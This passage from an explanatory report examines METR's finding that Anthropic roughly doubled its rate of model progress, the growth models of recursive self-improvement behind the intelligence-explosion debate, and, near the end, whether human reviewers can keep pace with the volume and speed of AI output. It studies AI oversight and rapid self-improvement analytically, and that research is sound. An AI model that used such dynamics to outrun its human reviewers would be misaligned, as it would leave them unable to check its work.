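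Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR went about it. A small team, with the working hours of two or three full-time employees, spent a little over eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list from METR, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up from AI, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.)

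METR did not try the unreleased models itself, so the benchmark scores in its assessment are Anthropic's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked only from records and interviews and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though the access went beyond what METR had expected.

METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

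The assessment also came at an awkward time. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. A finding of faster research could please investors and alarm regulators, so it isn't clear which finding Anthropic would have preferred.

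### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers.

According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on a company's own records exist, but the public can't see them. They would be far better than estimates by outsiders, who have to guess the training compute.

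Readers can examine the published index scores and dispute the trend, but they can't check METR's judgment about what caused it because most of the supporting evidence isn't public. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it.

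There are some reasons to trust METR here. It published its complaint about the redactions while acknowledging that it could lose future access over such criticism. It also doesn't seem to have been hoping for this result. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

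### A doubled rate of progress

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, AECI, which covers both released and unreleased models. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Comparison | Recent rate relative to the earlier one |
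|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend in METR's graph at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period. So Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

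This does not mean that Anthropic's models became twice as capable, because AECI has no natural zero either. The ratio of two slopes is still meaningful, since it doesn't depend on where the zero is or how large a point is.

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assume, a slope 1.9 times as steep raises the yearly growth factor of effective compute to the power of 1.9. If a company's effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would now grow about 79-fold. A rate that has doubled once doesn't have to double again, so Anthropic could stay at 29 points a year for a decade.

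METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, better methods must account for all of it, apart from any gains from models using more compute while answering. Suppose software had provided 55% of Anthropic's earlier progress, in line with the share Ho and colleagues estimate for the frontier. If compute's contribution stayed the same while the total rate of progress rose 1.9-fold, software's contribution must have risen about 2.6-fold.

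The acceleration itself is less certain than the 95% interval suggests, because that interval applies to only one way of analysing the scores. At least one alternative gave an acceleration of only 10%, though none showed a slowdown. METR must have relied partly on evidence that readers can't see when it settled on "about twice".

The lower figure for all developers, 1.4x, is harder to dismiss. METR says it may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the steep rise since then is a correction rather than progress.

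Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the measured gap between the best models depends on fewer and fewer hard questions. METR is unsure how well gains on well-specified tasks carry over to broader ability. Epoch AI's tests on its own work raised the same doubt.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this guess to a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. That matches a calculation in which AI and other causes multiply to give a total of 2x, with AI contributing 2^0.8, or 1.74x, and other causes 2^0.2, or 1.15x. At the low and high ends of METR's range for the total, an 80% share gives AI speed-ups of 1.2x and 2.4x.

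The AI share depends on an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which can't be checked by direct comparison. According to METR, AI working on its own can't yet contribute much to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life" that this could soon change. Most of the effect would therefore have to come from AI speeding up work that people still direct. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

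Anthropic's researchers disagreed. dprkay counted eleven who are quoted in the assessment. One named hiring as the biggest factor, and another put it among the top two. A third favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up progress have risen quickly. In April 2026, it published a system card, a document that describes a model and its tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. There it put the effect of AI "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress. By September, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

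Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's figures count against METR's conclusion. GPT-6.2 is not far behind Claude Opus 5.5, so if AI nearly doubles the pace of research at Anthropic, it should have a similar effect at OpenAI, but the number of experiments per researcher there has barely risen. However, most of the growth in OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools came after July 2026, and a model takes months to train, so much of the effect could not yet have appeared in finished models. The objection would be a good one if the researchers had been using AI this heavily for a year.

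### What staff believe about their own speed

Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about 12x. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment but thinks the figure is plausible, because doubling overall progress may require AI to multiply research labour about tenfold. The median answer in a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff was 4x.

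People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 open-source developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each coding task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. This was partly because they had little experience with AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because both the models and the people using them have changed. METR ran another trial in late 2025. METR researcher Kwa (2026) explains that developers have since come to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could not run a randomized trial to measure its effect. Self-reports have become more important partly because METR could no longer use this better method.

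The old error may not carry over to the 12x figure, but if it does, correcting for it would still leave 8x. A task that took an hour without AI took about 1.2 hours with it, while the developers believed it took 0.8, so they were off by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size could make a small loss look like a gain, but it would not make a very large gain disappear.

A later survey gives a stronger reason for doubt. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for the value of what they produced. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needs one. The speed estimate counts all the time saved, even though the researcher would never have built the dashboard by hand.

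METR looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, which also weakens the survey.

METR had criticised Anthropic's surveys before. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but thought the survey was weak evidence for this.

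Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also considers the 4x figure for March very unlikely. It takes the figure to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding.

The amount of code people produce is a check that doesn't depend on their opinions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa converted it into an estimate of research output with a standard formula from economics:

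output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. Kwa then considered why a line of code might now be worth less. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. Developers in the 2025 trial also wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, and correcting for this too lowers the estimate to around 2x. Kwa's central figure for coding help alone is 2.5x, and other METR staff disagree with Kwa's model.

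By the same formula, a 12x gain from coding alone would require 144 times as much code. Either Anthropic's internal models now also help a great deal with the rest of the job, or 12x mostly measures how much faster people finish the tasks they give to AI. The second seems more likely, given how METR's respondents answered, but AI probably contributes something outside coding too.

### One speed-up for each company

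Something other than AI assistance may explain the steeper slope. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024, when reasoning models were new and coding agents were too weak for anyone to credit them with it. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both that speed-up and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that Anthropic adopted it later.

Anthropic and OpenAI each seem to have sped up once, by a factor of about two. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reinforcement learning, one of them should by now be progressing about four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic was progressing slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, and it is slightly faster again now that both have. That let it catch up and set the pace of frontier progress, as OpenAI had done before.

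This account would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes every developer. OpenAI had already sped up during most of the baseline period, so the industry as a whole accelerated less after October 2025 relative to that baseline. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate at Anthropic among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller than its estimate.

METR's data on unreleased models does little to settle the question, because those models continue the steep trend, and a one-time change in method would also produce one. OpenAI's faster pace lasted well beyond 2024, which shows that such a change can keep progress fast for a long time.

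The timing favours nostalgebraist's account of the start of the acceleration. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code output per person at the end of 2025 was only 2.5 times the old level, which by the same formula means a 1.6x gain in research output. The models behind the late-2025 acceleration came mostly from even earlier work, when AI helped less. METR also believes causes other than AI probably influenced that period.

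The cause of the current fast pace is less clear. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area, so it was in a good position to notice if a larger reinforcement learning budget was the main cause. It still attributed the pace mostly to AI. dprkay also points out that reinforcement learning may already take so much of the training compute that its share can't double again. If a growing share had been driving the gains, they should slow once it stops growing.

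### A jump with a new class of model

Anthropic's other big change was Claude Mythos, a class of model above its earlier flagship, Opus. A single large increase in model size would raise the scores once, after which progress would return to its old rate. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, and a new class adds another 10. The company gains 25 points that year, which looks like a 1.7-fold acceleration, and then 15 again the next year.

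Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at released models can make a case for this, but the unreleased models count against it. METR dated each unreleased model to when most of Anthropic's staff gained access to it, and scores kept climbing steeply after Mythos Preview instead of returning to the earlier slope. Adding the newest models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9x.

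That rules out a jump alone, but not a jump with a smaller acceleration. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview, a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the later models quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos Preview to affect Anthropic's research raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

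METR's finding about training compute doesn't exclude a jump either, because compute could have grown at its usual rate over the whole period while individual models fell above or below the trend. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on trend while Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were well below it, which would make the step from one class to the other look larger than the underlying change.

Progress accelerates even without Mythos. In dprkay's version of the graph without Mythos-class models, the other recent models improve by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. But Anthropic may have trained them partly on outputs from Mythos. If so, much of their rise is catch-up progress, and it should slow as they close the gap.

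All of these fits use few models, and the data points are not fully independent. Two of the unreleased models share dates with released ones, so dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same base models. The index scores also have wide error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that the apparent changes in slope could be noise.

More scores from Anthropic would help separate the explanations. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in the two quarters after the slope first changed. If AI assistance drives the slope, that increase should have made it even steeper during 2026, and further growth in assistance should do the same in 2027. dprkay's guess of 1.5x followed by 2x would, if correct, be an early sign of this, but a single straight line since October 2025 fits the existing scores almost as well.

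## Growth models of whether doublings will come faster

If AI does some of the work of improving AI, each doubling could take less time than the one before. Yudkowsky (1996) made an early version of this argument, about hardware, in the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In its opening lines, which Papworth's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005) reproduces, Yudkowsky writes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that once AIs as capable as people do that work, it doubles every two "subjective years", meaning two years as the AIs experience them.

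The first doubling therefore takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so their next two subjective years pass in one calendar year, the two after that in six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Using the computing speeds of the time and a guess at the human brain's processing power, the essay arrived at 2021.

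The unstated premise is that returns don't diminish, so every doubling takes the same two subjective years. If each doubling instead took twice as much work as the last, AIs that were twice as fast each time would still need two calendar years for each one. Progress would stay exponential, but the doublings would not come faster.

Computer chess shows how far the premise can fail. Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) points out that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computers and algorithms improved exponentially. Each additional 100 rating points, enough to beat the previous version 64% of the time, required multiplying the inputs again.

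### Research that gets harder

Modern models keep Yudkowsky's loop but allow for diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With the letters changed, it is

growth rate of S = θ · E^a · S^(−b)

S is the level of software, for example the number of hours of human-level research that a fixed amount of computing can produce. E is research effort, and the constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. It is normally below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If a is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0.5 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time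 S quadruples.

As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring. Suppose AI takes over all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to S. Putting S in the place of E gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(a − b)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the last. Doublings speed up if a is larger than b, or equivalently if the ratio r = a/b is above 1. Yudkowsky's argument is the special case in which a is 1 and b is 0.

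The table follows two cases in which the first doubling takes three months.

| | a − b = 0.2 | a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 times as long | 1.15 times as long |
| Sixth doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 weeks | 12 months |
| First ten doublings together | 17 months | 60 months |
| All doublings together | about 23 months | no limit |

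With a equal to b, every doubling would take three months and the first ten would take 30.

The value of r shows whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, r is 1.2 and the doublings add up to about 45 months. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the doublings add up to about 88 months.

### Why the infinity is not a forecast

In the first column, software becomes infinitely good after 23 months because the equation has no upper limit for S and lets the AI researchers use every improvement immediately. By the 41st doubling, the AIs would have less than nine hours to find the improvements, test them and train their successors, whereas the largest training runs now take months.

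*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines this delay, which it calls the generation time, or the time it takes to go once around the loop. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, a harder condition to meet than recent economic models imply. A neglected middle possibility is that growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose the nth doubling takes 3/n months, so the first takes 3 months, the second 1.5 and the third 1. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which growth becomes infinite.

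An r above 1 is therefore best read as a claim that the next several doublings will each come faster than the last. How many do so depends on how far software is from its physical limits and how quickly each cycle of AI improving AI software can run.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data on r come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how much each change improves it and how many tests they run, which measures both progress and effort. Epoch AI converted the rating gains into equivalent amounts of computing time and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is just over one standard error away, so the data don't rule out an r above 1.

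Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve satisfiability problems. The median estimates of r were all above 1, but none was statistically significant. Each estimate uses a single average growth rate for software and a count of people who published relevant work, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The vision data measure how much computing it takes to train a model, but the equation needs the amount it takes to run one. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 in 2020, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. Research effort seems to produce much better returns in software than in research generally, but Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence for a feedback loop that runs on software alone, and it calls for better methods and data.

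Eth and Davidson were more confident in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency had doubled every eight months for training and about every four months for running a model, so they used six months for both. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1.

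This makes r only as reliable as the historical doubling time. If research effort doubled every 12 months, a six-month doubling time for software gives an r of 2, which means doublings speed up, but an 18-month one gives 0.67, which means they slow down. Retraining experiments found a doubling time of about 18 months when compute stays fixed, as it would in a software-only loop. Those experiments left out post-training, so 18 months is probably too long.

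### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what happens after a company fully automates its AI research. They suppose that it replaces every researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant throughout. They drew the main inputs at random from wide ranges:

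| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x to 32x | 8x |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Efficiency gains left before software hits its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 | 10^11 |

In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. A "year of progress" means the combined progress from hardware and software in a year at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that software provided half of that progress, so three years of progress equals six years' worth of software progress.

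They describe the result as a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a good deal of guesswork, and one can reproduce much of it without the feedback loop. A constant sixfold speed-up would also deliver six years of software progress in a year. Their distribution for the initial speed-up, which is uniform on a logarithmic scale, gives a 60% chance of at least 6x. Ten years of progress would need a constant 20x, which has a 17% chance. The match is partly luck, because some simulations speed up after the start while others slow down or hit the ceiling. Still, it suggests that the headline figures depend at least as much on the guess about the initial speed-up as on r.

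That guess comes from several sources, including a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly, they estimated that such AI would speed up overall progress by 2x to 20x. Their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up came to almost three times as much on average.

The simulation also assumes a limit to what software can do, and r falls by an equal amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at that limit. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. Progress would speed up for between three and nine doublings and then begin to slow, although it would still be much faster than before automation.

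### Scarce compute for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments to run. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. When σ is zero, thinking and experiments work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

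Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what a lasting acceleration requires in each case. In the notation used above:

| Elasticity | Condition for a runaway loop |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | a is larger than b |
| σ equal to 1 | a, multiplied by labour's share of research, is larger than b |
| σ below 1 | b is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

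The condition in the middle row is already hard to meet. If labour's share is one half, r has to exceed 2, and if it is one third, r has to exceed 3. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes an adjustment of this kind. The condition in the last row comes close to ruling out an explosion. Whitfill and Wu note that if ideas got easier to find as software improved, human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves.

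They then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests they could substitute compute for employees. On this interpretation, they estimated σ at 2.58.

But frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would not increase progress.

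The data are too limited to choose between the two. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their count of near-frontier experiments depends on this assumption, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. A company could learn more by randomly assigning its research teams different compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

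Even if σ is below 1, the loop can run for a while before limited compute stops it. A company's research might reach five times today's pace and then stay there. That would be a very large change for anyone trying to follow the research, though not an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's sense.

One objection to these models is that each generation of AI takes months to train, which limits the speed of the loop. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the training runs. A variant of Davidson and Houlden's simulation that includes this still supports their broad conclusion. A harder objection to answer is that if the best algorithms show their advantage only at larger scales, as the transformer did, a loop with fixed compute would miss many of the gains on which the estimates of r are based.

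### Tasks that resist automation

The equation with E proportional to S applies only once AI does all the research. Until then, the work that people still do limits how fast research can go. If AI made nine tenths of a project instantaneous and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the project would finish ten times as fast, and better AI would not make it any faster. The remaining tenth could well include judging which results matter, since models did poorly at this when Epoch AI tested them on its own work.

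Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is making AI research much easier and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but argues that this will not turn into a fast takeoff. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that automating AI research may not be enough to reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), because progress in other fields may depend on collecting data from the outside world, which takes time however good the researchers are. Tadepalli also finds it plausible that "fuzzy" tasks will be a bottleneck, but has not studied this closely.

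Davidson and Houlden also deliberately leave out pauses for people to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe and assess the legal risk. Their 60% estimate therefore applies to a company that doesn't stop for such reviews. If a company required a month of review for each new generation, each generation would take at least a month.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Most of this work was theoretical until November 2026, when METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the speedup to AI. Cotra used that finding to estimate how much AI was adding to Anthropic's research labour.

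The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, so software must account for the whole increase. If software used to provide half of the growth, its contribution must triple for the total to double. If it used to provide two thirds, its contribution must rise 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it. This step is sound, given METR's finding. With only the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI, the same calculation gives about 2x to 2.4x.

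The second step estimates how much labour the faster software progress would take. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and that σ is 1, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. This result is very sensitive to labour's share. If the share were two thirds instead of half, the range would be about 3 to 5 times as much labour, and if it were one third, 8 to 27 times. If σ were close to zero, no amount of labour would be enough, and the acceleration would need a different explanation.

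The argument also requires that compute for experiments stayed on its old trend, and Tadepalli has a good objection to this. METR's finding was about training compute. Anthropic could have kept its training runs on trend while greatly increasing its compute for experiments, and Tadepalli thinks this is a likely driver of the acceleration. Under Cotra's assumptions, each doubling of experiment compute above the trend halves the labour needed. Tripling the pace of software progress would take nine times the labour if experiment compute stayed on trend, but only 4.5 times if it were twice the trend level.

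The last step allows for research getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the labour gain must be about 10x. She is right to adjust upward, but the size of the adjustment depends on b. If Anthropic's software is now two doublings ahead of where it would have been without AI, the labour needed rises by a further factor of 1.7 with b at 0.2, or 3 with b at 0.4. An initial 6x would then become 10x or 18x.

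METR's uncertainty widens the range further. If AI's contribution to the overall pace is between 1.2x and 2.4x, the first two steps give 1.7x to 14x. Cotra says a figure substantially above or below 10x is plausible. Anthropic staff gave a similar figure of 12x, but it adds little support because it is self-reported.

Cotra's 10x also means more than having ten times as many researchers. It means that each researcher gets ten days of work done every day. A team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person, because its members have to coordinate and some of their work overlaps. Anthropic probably could not have achieved a 10x gain by hiring any number of people.

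Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues nearly forecast this. They expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems that it would prefer as researchers to a team of the best human researchers in the world. According to Tadepalli, they also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of that year.

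The compounding is the weakest part of the argument. By Cotra's third step, the labour gain must grow just to keep the pace constant. For the pace to rise further, the gain must grow faster than the research gets harder, so the question is again whether r exceeds 1. Anthropic's scores so far show a faster pace, but they don't clearly show that it keeps rising.

### Davidson's reading of the same evidence

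Tom Davidson, who had worked on both of the 2025 papers, responded to METR's findings more cautiously. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) distinguishes the conclusion that full automation of AI research will come sooner from the conclusion that progress will keep accelerating after that, even with fixed compute. People tend to conflate the two. Davidson changed his mind a lot about the first.

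For the second question, he divides the loop into three links. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Each link's strength is the percentage increase in its output for a 1% increase in its input. The loop speeds up if the three strengths multiply to more than 1. If scarce compute limits the middle link's strength to 0.5, the other two must multiply to more than 2 for the loop to speed up.

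Davidson now thinks the first link, from better software to more research labour, is much stronger than he had believed. Anthropic's models improved by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and he had not expected such a modest improvement to add so much labour. The basic equation sets the link's strength at exactly 1 because it assumes that better software only allows more copies of the same researcher to run. If better software also makes each copy smarter, the strength is higher than 1.

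Davidson's view of the second link changed little. METR's finding counts against the extreme position that extra labour barely helps without extra compute. It does not test the more moderate position, which he considers more plausible, that scarce compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. It also does not show what would happen to algorithms that need ever larger training runs.

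He raised his estimate of the third link slightly, because some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier. Someone who doubts that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration needs another explanation. Unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up, the remaining explanation is that research effort produces more progress than people thought, which also strengthens the loop.

The exception matters because Tadepalli suspects faster growth in experiment compute. If he is right, the evidence for all three links is weaker. Davidson concludes that the findings are definitely evidence for accelerating progress, but that it "could still go either way".

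### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Ramez Naam had argued the opposite in September, before METR published its assessment. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In terms of Davidson's links, the three strengths would multiply to only 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, totaling 12.5%.

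Naam links to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for the chart of the loop's strength. Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* attributes that paper to a newly formed group of economists called the Elasticity Institute. Two of the paper's nine authors warn in a note for METR (2026) that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently, and that this has caused a lot of confusion. Some of the disagreement between Naam and his opponents comes from these different definitions. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and denies only that the process will run away.

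Several of his reasons are familiar: real research is harder than benchmarks, ideas get harder to find, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He also argues that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current speed. Cotra draws a nearly opposite conclusion from the premise that ideas are getting harder to find. If that is true and progress has still doubled in speed, AI must be contributing a great deal. Without the doubling, the same premise suggests that AI is only making up for the growing difficulty.

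The doubling is therefore the crux, and later evidence has weakened this part of Naam's argument the most. He relied partly on there being no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment appeared less than six weeks later, and its evidence, though incomplete, is hard to reconcile with a loop as weak as 0.1. It would be easier to reconcile if most of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning or from more compute for experiments. Naam's estimate could be roughly right for a period when people still did most of the work, but too low once they do little of it.

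In his October piece *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of AI agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. This corresponds to a small value of a in the growth equation. If a were 0.3, a million times as many researchers would speed up progress about 63-fold, before allowing for a shortage of compute. Naam's doubt applies less to Cotra's 10x than to the simulations, because the 10x describes faster researchers rather than more of them.

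Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. He also expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith (2026), the economics writer who published both posts, explains why he has since come to doubt that the debate on AI safety should centre on a runaway loop. The slowing case in the first table gives some support to that view, because software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient in five years even though r is below 1 and every doubling takes longer than the last.

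## Whether people can still check what AI does

Even if each doubling takes longer than the last, AI systems will soon produce far more work than they do now, and someone has to check it. People can fall behind because there is more output than they can read (volume), because events are over before anyone looks (speed), or because they can't tell good work from bad even when they look carefully (difficulty).

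A shorter doubling time most directly increases the amount of AI work to check, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI workers while the number of human reviewers stays the same. It is less clear whether the work becomes harder to check, because a better model may do work that is harder to follow but may also explain it better. Whether people can check the work in time depends mostly on how fast AI systems act and how often people review them. Even if AI stopped improving, agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could act too fast for a weekly review to keep up.

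### More output than people can read

Suppose that reviewers read everything today, that output doubles every six months, and that the number of reviewers grows by 20% a year. After one year there is 4 times as much output and 1.2 times as many reviewers, so they can read 30% of it. After two years they can read 1.44/16, or 9%. In general,

share read after t years = (1 + g)^t / 2^(12t/T)

where g is the yearly growth in reviewers and T is the doubling time of output in months.

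| Output doubles every | Share read after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 60% | 36% |
| 6 months | 30% | 9% |
| 3.6 months | 12% | 1.4% |

Output can grow more slowly than software efficiency, because a company can use an efficiency gain to run a more capable model instead of more copies of the old one. Output can also grow faster. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that code commits (saved sets of changes) by Anthropic's software engineers rose fivefold in six months, or doubled about every two and a half months.

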